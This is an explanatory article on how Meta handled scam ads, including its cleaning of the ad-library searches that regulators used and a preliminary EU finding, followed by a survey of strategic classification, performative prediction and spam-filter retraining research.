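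A confirmed identity also lets the platform connect a person's accounts and close them all at once, just as authentication lets Gmail hold a domain responsible for its spam. It may help the police too. But scammers can get around the checks. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, reported that fake and stolen accounts were widespread and that advertisers used AI to forge documents.

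In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. When Meta's response didn't satisfy regulators, they extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024 and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, so Meta complied.

Meta found in tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which also required verification, that the checks immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year and ads that impersonated someone fell by 94%. But the ministry counted only those two kinds of scam, and by then it had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system and collecting reports from citizens. Meta's figure is therefore probably a better guide to what identity checks achieve on their own, at least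 at first.

Some of the scam ads moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and if Meta can't show their ads in one, its system shows them more often in the rest. If a scammer spends $1,000 evenly across five countries and one blocks the ads, the system can spend the same $1,000 in the other four, so each gets $250 of scam ads instead of $200. The block looks completely successful in the first country, but total spending on scam ads and Meta's revenue haven't changed. Meta's staff described this effect in 2025, noted that the harm to users would move as well, and concluded that only worldwide verification would avoid it.

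Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of its revenue in lost ads. It considered announcing such a plan in 2025 but dropped it, and according to the documents it decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said verification was "not a silver bullet".

Meta has since expanded its checks. Verified advertisers provided 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and Amin said the company hoped to reach 90% in 2026. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Meta's is a share of revenue. A few large companies can account for much of a platform's revenue, so Meta could reach 90% while leaving unchecked many of the small accounts that a banned scammer would use to return.

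### Cleaning up the searches that regulators use

Meta can also react to being measured. Since 2018, its Ad Library has let anyone search for ads on its platforms. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using these searches to judge how well Meta dealt with scams, and Meta feared that the regulators would make it verify all advertisers.

According to the documents, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to look for scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100 such ads, with none in the last four days. Staff wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A member of Japan's ruling party said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the requirement. Meta then used the same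 method in other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil.

Stone said this was not misleading. When Meta deletes a scam ad from the library, it also removes the ad from its platforms, so users in Japan did see fewer scams. He added that staff check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform.

This is true if the searches find a representative sample of ads, but the clean-up made the sample unrepresentative. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, it has removed 10% of the scam ads, but the regulators see a 100% drop. They could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of all the ads that users see, or by using new search terms that Meta can't predict.

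The change in Meta's behaviour resembles evasion. Regulators judged Meta by a simple test, and Meta improved its result much more than it improved what the test was meant to measure. Meta also began rechecking every ad that appeared in a search of the library. This catches some scams that the first check missed, but it focuses the extra effort on ads that people search for.

### The European Commission's preliminary finding

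On December 3, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for users. The finding concerns how Meta assessed the risk from scam ads and what it did to reduce it. The press release, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, reports that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU.

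The European Commission's account matches much of what Reuters had described. The Commission believes that Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large numbers, often automatically, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). It also found that users lacked adequate tools for reporting such ads. Meta had identified the risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but it had stayed largely the same. An EU official called Meta's existing measures "easily circumventable", according to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*.

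The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers or establish their identity in another effective way. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants Meta to exchange warnings about suspected scams with banks and other trusted organisations. Banks can see where a victim's money went, which an ad system usually can't. If several victims of different ads paid the same account, Meta could connect advertisers that otherwise appear unrelated.

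Stone wrote that Meta "flat out" rejects the finding, adding that it was preliminary and overlooked work that users don't see. He pointed to the 159 million scam ads that Meta had removed in 2025. The company also says it has removed 16 million accounts connected to criminal scam centres.

Meta can now examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts that revenue at more than $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. In the documents that Reuters saw, Meta's staff had expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads and noted that the ads brought in far more. A fine near the maximum would exceed the revenue from the ads, as the threatened fines did in Taiwan.

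## When repeated retraining settles, cycles or fails

Two mathematical frameworks describe how a system and its participants react to each other. Strategic classification starts from what participants gain by being accepted and how hard it is for them to change, and is mainly useful for choosing a rule. Performative prediction assumes only that the data depend on the model in use, leaving out participants' reasons. It is mainly useful for working out what happens when an operator keeps retraining.

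### Why an operator that expects gaming raises its threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule, and each participant then decides whether to change its features. A participant does so only if the change would get it accepted and acceptance is worth more than the effort or money the change takes. The operator wants to judge participants by their original features.

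Suppose a mail provider gives each bulk sender a reputation score from 0 to 100. Before anyone tries to raise their score, senders are spread evenly across the scale, with honest senders above 60 and spammers below. Reaching the inbox is worth $20 to any sender, and raising the score by a point costs $1.

If the provider sets the threshold at 60, every spammer who scores above 40 buys enough points to get in. If it sets the threshold at 80, a spammer would have to spend more than $20, so none does. Honest senders still get in, but those who score below 80 must now pay to do so.

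| Threshold | Spammers who get in | Average cost per honest sender | Average cost if a point costs honest senders $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Those above 40 | $0 | $0 |
| 70 | Those above 50 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 80 | None | $5 | $10 |

The cost falls mostly on honest senders who look a little like spammers. At a threshold of 80, a sender with a natural score of 61 spends $19 of its $20 gain, while one with a score of 90 spends nothing.

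Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average in the table the social burden. It is the least that honest participants would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not they would choose to spend it. For a broad class of costs, they proved that any threshold more accurate than the ordinary one also imposes a higher burden. They recommend weighing accuracy against burden and often choosing an intermediate threshold. In the example, raising the threshold to 70 keeps out half of the spammers who would have bought their way in, with a quarter of the burden of raising it to 80.

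The last column could describe small shops without technical staff. At a threshold of 80, a small shop with a score of 65 would have to spend $30 for something worth $20, so it gives up and its mail goes to spam. The same happens to a quarter of honest small shops. Milli and colleagues show that a disadvantaged group can bear more of the burden in this way, and that the gap widens as the operator becomes more accurate. They illustrate this with FICO credit score data.

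### Relying on what is expensive to fake

Real systems use many features, some of which are easier to fake than others. Hardt and colleagues mention research showing that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to select pupils, some families would soon buy books they had no intention of reading.

The operator's problem is manageable if each state has its own price and a participant pays only the difference to move between states. Moving from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 books. The operator can then rank all items by how expensive they are to imitate and choose a single threshold on that ranking. To find it, the operator tries each possible threshold on labelled examples, works out who would pay to pass, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

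Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5, and sets the value of acceptance at 2. Each change is therefore either worth making or not, and the difficulty comes from the pattern of who would gain by imitating whom.

The researchers tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. Half of the reviews were labelled as spam. They used 15 features and guessed how much changing each one would hurt a spammer. They assumed that writing more words would do little harm, and that removing a web link or phone number would do ten times as much, because the spam would then no longer bring in customers. They compared the resulting classifier with a standard linear support vector machine, which doesn't account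 for spammers changing their reviews to avoid detection.

The researchers gave the simulated spammers different costs from those their classifier assumed. Their classifier still did better than the standard one when spammers made even small changes. A mixture of the two often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming well. The reviews were real, but a formula produced the spammers' reactions, so the experiment doesn't show how Apontador's actual spammers would have responded.

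### When the data depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that appears after the operator deploys model $\theta$. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on an item $Z$, retraining means choosing

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Each round of retraining produces the model that best fits the data from participants' reactions to the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it leads to returns the same model. The operator can then stop retraining, as long as participants keep reacting in the same way.

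Suppose an operator predicts how many thousand spam messages a day will use a certain trick, and works harder to block the trick when it predicts more. Spammers react, so the actual daily average, in thousands, is $1+k\theta$, where $\theta$ is the prediction and $k$ is negative. If $k$ is −0.5, spammers send 500 fewer of these messages for every thousand the operator predicts. Each time the operator retrains, it changes its prediction to the latest average.

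| $k$ | Successive predictions, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688 | Settles at 0.667 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Alternates for ever |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | Swings grow without limit |

All three cases have a stable prediction at $1/(1-k)$. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by $k$, so the predictions approach it only if $k$ is between −1 and 1. The number of messages can't fall below zero, so with $k$ at −1.2 it would in practice alternate between 0 and 1,000.

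The general theorem has the same form. It measures the strength of the reaction by the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, the smallest number for which

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of models. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

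$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change with the data or the model. In the squared-error example, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $k$.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Retraining may still settle, especially if the operator makes smaller changes to the model. If the operator with $k$ at −1.2 averages each new figure with its previous prediction, it predicts 0.5, 0.45 and then 0.455, which is almost exactly the stable point.

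Sometimes no model is stable, which can happen when participants react suddenly to a change in the prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the best model is 1/2 but no model is stable. To see how this can happen, suppose a filter predicts whether spammers will use a trick, where 1 means they use it and 0 means they don't. If they use it whenever the prediction is 1/2 or less and drop it whenever the prediction is higher, no prediction matches the data it produces. A prediction of 1/2 has the smallest squared error, but retraining would immediately move it to 1.

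A single spammer may well react this suddenly, because a disguise is either worth its cost or not. Many spammers with different costs change at different points, so their combined response is smoother. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this reliance on smooth reactions, instead of on participants' utilities, as the main difference between performative prediction and the other models it surveys.

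### Why the resting point may not be the best one

Retraining finds the model that best fits the latest data but doesn't account for how the new model will change the data, so it can stop too early. Suppose the mail provider starts with a threshold of 60 and raises it by a point whenever that would reduce errors on its latest records.

Spammers who naturally score between 40 and 60 have all paid to reach exactly 60, so the provider raises the threshold to 61, and most of them pay to reach that too. As the provider keeps raising the threshold, more honest senders also have to pay to reach it. At 70, half of the senders who have paid to reach the threshold are spammers and half are honest. Based on its records, the provider expects a further increase to block as many honest senders as spammers, so it stops. In fact, the honest senders would pay another dollar and get through again. At 80 there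 would be no errors, although honest senders would bear four times the burden they bear at 70.

The best model can also be one that is deliberately inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the coin would land heads 70% of the time without any effect from the forecast, and each percentage point of the forecast above 50% adds a quarter of a point, the stable forecast is 76.7%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But the forecast with the smallest squared error is 90%, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The higher forecast has a smaller error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If each point adds only a tenth of a point, the stable and best forecasts are much closer, at 72.2% and 75%.

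*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even lead to the worst possible model. In its example, this happens when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, so the convergence condition still holds.

A platform that chooses how prominently to show an ad could have this problem. Let $\theta$ be the prominence and $z$ the clicks per showing, and suppose the platform's profit is $z\theta-\tfrac12\theta^2$, where the second term is the cost of annoying users. More prominence brings more clicks, so $z=0.75\,\theta$. At a prominence of 1, the profit is 0.25. The platform then treats the 0.75 clicks as fixed and calculates that a prominence of 0.75 would be best. Clicks fall, so it cuts the prominence again, and repeated cuts bring both prominence and profit toward zero.

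### Participants who react slowly

In the cases so far, participants react fully before the operator retrains. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) lets the data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In its spam simulation, spammers want a low spam score but lose something when their message moves away from the one they originally wanted to send. They also lose something by changing the current version, so they change it a little at a time.

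If spammers cover a fifth of the remaining distance to their eventual reaction in each round, an operator that measures the effect of a new filter after one round sees only 20% of that reaction, and needs 21 rounds to see 99%. Waiting that long before each update would leave the operator with a poor filter most of the time.

Izzo and colleagues' method adjusts the filter without waiting for the data to settle. It compares recent versions of the filter with the data that followed each one to estimate how far the data would eventually move if the filter stayed the same, then adjusts the filter for that reaction. In the spam simulation, it found the best filter in 6 deployments. Repeated gradient descent, which adjusts the filter slightly to fit each new batch of data, settled at a stable filter with about 10% more loss. In another experiment, the data took 64 rounds to settle, but the method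 came close to the best model within 50.

Slow reactions can also make simple retraining more stable. In the example where $k$ is −1.2, the swings die out if spammers move only halfway towards their new behaviour in each round. This has the same effect as the operator averaging new figures with old ones.

The simulated spammers all followed one formula. The method also assumes that the data will settle if the filter stays the same. Izzo and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for strategic participants, who have no reason to change again once they have what they want.

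### Operators who don't know participants' costs

The operator of a real spam filter sees the message that a spammer sends, but not the original or how hard it was to change. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) studies an operator in this position. The table shows the error rates of two filters in one of the paper's examples.

| | On mail written in response to filter A | On mail written in response to filter B |
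|---|---|---|
| Errors by filter A | 20% | 90% |
| Errors by filter B | 5% | 25% |

Suppose an operator uses A, which has a 20% error rate in use. It tests both filters on its recorded mail, where B makes only 5% errors, so it switches. Spammers react, and B's error rate rises to 25%. Tested on the newly recorded mail, A makes 90% errors, so the operator keeps B, even though A did better in use. Chen and colleagues proved that in this example no sequence of choices can both do well on the recorded mail and come close to the best filter's error rate in actual use.

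The Grinder algorithm needs only a limit, $\delta$, on how far participants can change a message. The original message is then at most $\delta$ from the one the operator received, and any other version the sender might have written is at most $2\delta$ away. If a filter's boundary is more than $2\delta$ from the received message, the filter would have made the same decision about every possible version. The operator can therefore tell how such a filter would have done on this message without deploying it.

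Over $T$ rounds, the total excess loss relative to the best fixed filter grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many rounds roughly halve the average excess loss per round. Chen and colleagues assume that the operator learns the true label of each message and that participants consider only the current round.

### Practising against simulated spammers

In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) consider repeated retraining a weak defence, because spammers adapt quickly and labelling new mail is expensive. They propose that the operator retrain against simulated spammers before deployment. A program works out how a spammer would alter each known spam message to get past the current filter, adds the altered versions to the training data and retrains the filter. It repeats this until it finds no new altered versions.

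Because the program never deletes a disguise from the training data, it must eventually stop if the number of possible messages is finite. In the experiments it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. When it stops, the final training loss is an upper limit on the lowest loss any filter of that type could achieve on those spams after the simulated spammer reacts. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator removes old disguises or gives them less weight.

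In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on real spam, using 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007. An ordinary classifier trained on the earliest 2,000 emails became steadily less accurate on later mail. A second classifier, trained on the same emails plus simulated spam designed to get past it, was generally less accurate than the first on mail up to 2001 but more accurate in later years. Results on fake Amazon reviews were similar.

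The classifier usually did best when the amount of simulated spam was 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training set, and 25% gave the worst results in almost every year of the email test. The results also depended heavily on where the simulated spammer started, so an operator who had to choose these settings in advance might gain less.

Nobody had deployed Benfield and colleagues' classifier, so the spammers in this collection were not reacting to it. The test shows that simulated disguises can resemble later spam, but it does not show what would happen once spammers studied the classifier.

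### Rules with a random element

If an operator always uses the same rule, an attacker can do as much as it allows without being flagged. Suppose an intruder with a stolen account can copy 10, 20 or 30 files a day, and each file is worth $1. Getting caught costs the intruder, who keeps the files already copied, $40 in lost future income. A detector that always flags 20 files or more limits the intruder to 10 files and $10 a day. It also flags every honest employee who copies 20 or 30.

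The operator can get the same protection with fewer false alarms by choosing the limit at random each day. The operator flags 20 files or more on a quarter of days, only 30 files on another quarter, and nothing on the other half.

| Files copied | Chance of getting caught | Intruder's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | $10 |
| 20 | 25% | $20 − $10 = $10 |
| 30 | 50% | $30 − $20 = $10 |

The intruder can't make more than $10. If honest employees copy 20 files on 10% of days and 30 files on 2%, the fixed limit raises a false alarm on 12% of their days and the random limit on 3.5%.

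In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) analysed games of this kind in general and found that the defender must randomise at equilibrium, but needs only rules that set a limit on the attacker's gain. The attacker mostly imitates normal behaviour, choosing only the patterns that gain it the most.

The operator may not know what the attacker wants. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) assume that it knows the possible types of attacker and the probability of each. They also allow an attacker to gain nothing when caught, which is more realistic for bank fraud. The best defence is still randomized. It depends on only a few numbers, however many different messages are possible, so the operator can learn it from labelled data.

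These results depend on getting caught being expensive for the attacker. If the intruder could replace a stolen account for $1, a 50% chance of losing it would hardly matter. This may be true of spammers who send millions of messages from cheap accounts. An honest sender might also object if the same message arrives one day and goes to spam the next.

### How well the models fit the cases

Performative prediction explains the alternating spam game well. A small change in a word's weight can make the simulated spammer drop the word completely, so the reaction is too strong and sudden for the convergence theorem to apply. Each new model is also fitted only to the latest round, so nothing dampens the swings. The framework describes real spammers less well, because the theorem assumes that the same filter always produces the same data, whereas a spammer who has learned a new trick will not forget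 it when an operator brings back an old filter.

Strategic classification assumes that participants change their behaviour only if they benefit under the current rule. Gradual poisoning violates this assumption, because an attacker who sends meaningless traffic gains nothing from it until the detector has retrained. Performative prediction can still describe the resulting data. For example, an attacker who supplies a fixed share of the traffic to the detector that learns a centre can eventually move the centre no further, and retraining then leaves it in its displaced position. An operator that saw its detector settle there could wrongly conclude that the detector was safe.

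The bid cycles at Overture need a different explanation, since advertisers were reacting to one another rather than to a new rule. The cycles contradict the argument that participants stop changing once they have what they want, because each advertiser could lose its position when a competitor raised its bid. The models might describe average bids over several cycles, but a seller that measured bids over a few hours would get different results under the same rule.

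All of the models have trouble with actions that nobody has listed. Suppose spammers discover a way to raise their reputation score for 10 cents a point, and honest senders don't know about it. Even a spammer with a score of 0 can now reach the threshold of 80 for $8, so the threshold keeps no spammers out. Honest senders still pay an average of $5 each. The threshold of 80 was best under the old costs, but it is now worse than a threshold of 60, which would also let every spammer in but would cost honest senders nothing.

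The tests with a wrong cost function give only limited reassurance about this, because Hardt and colleagues changed how hard each known feature was to alter but did not give spammers a new kind of change. Li and Vorobeychik show that leaving out an option can matter a lot. Many models measure a disguise by the number of words changed, so they count swapping a word for a close variant as two changes, although the swap hardly harms the message. When the researchers lowered the penalty for such swaps, the errors of four standard classifiers rose sharply on Enron email, and rose further as more variants became available.

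The spammer who hid an extra attachment from Gmail's users did something that a model listing only changes to the visible message would have left out. Records of earlier spam could not have shown how much effort it took. Scammers who rented protected advertising accounts on Meta also changed something other than the ad. An operator can add such actions to its model once it has seen them, but the earlier calculations of the best threshold, the resting point or the right random mix no longer apply.
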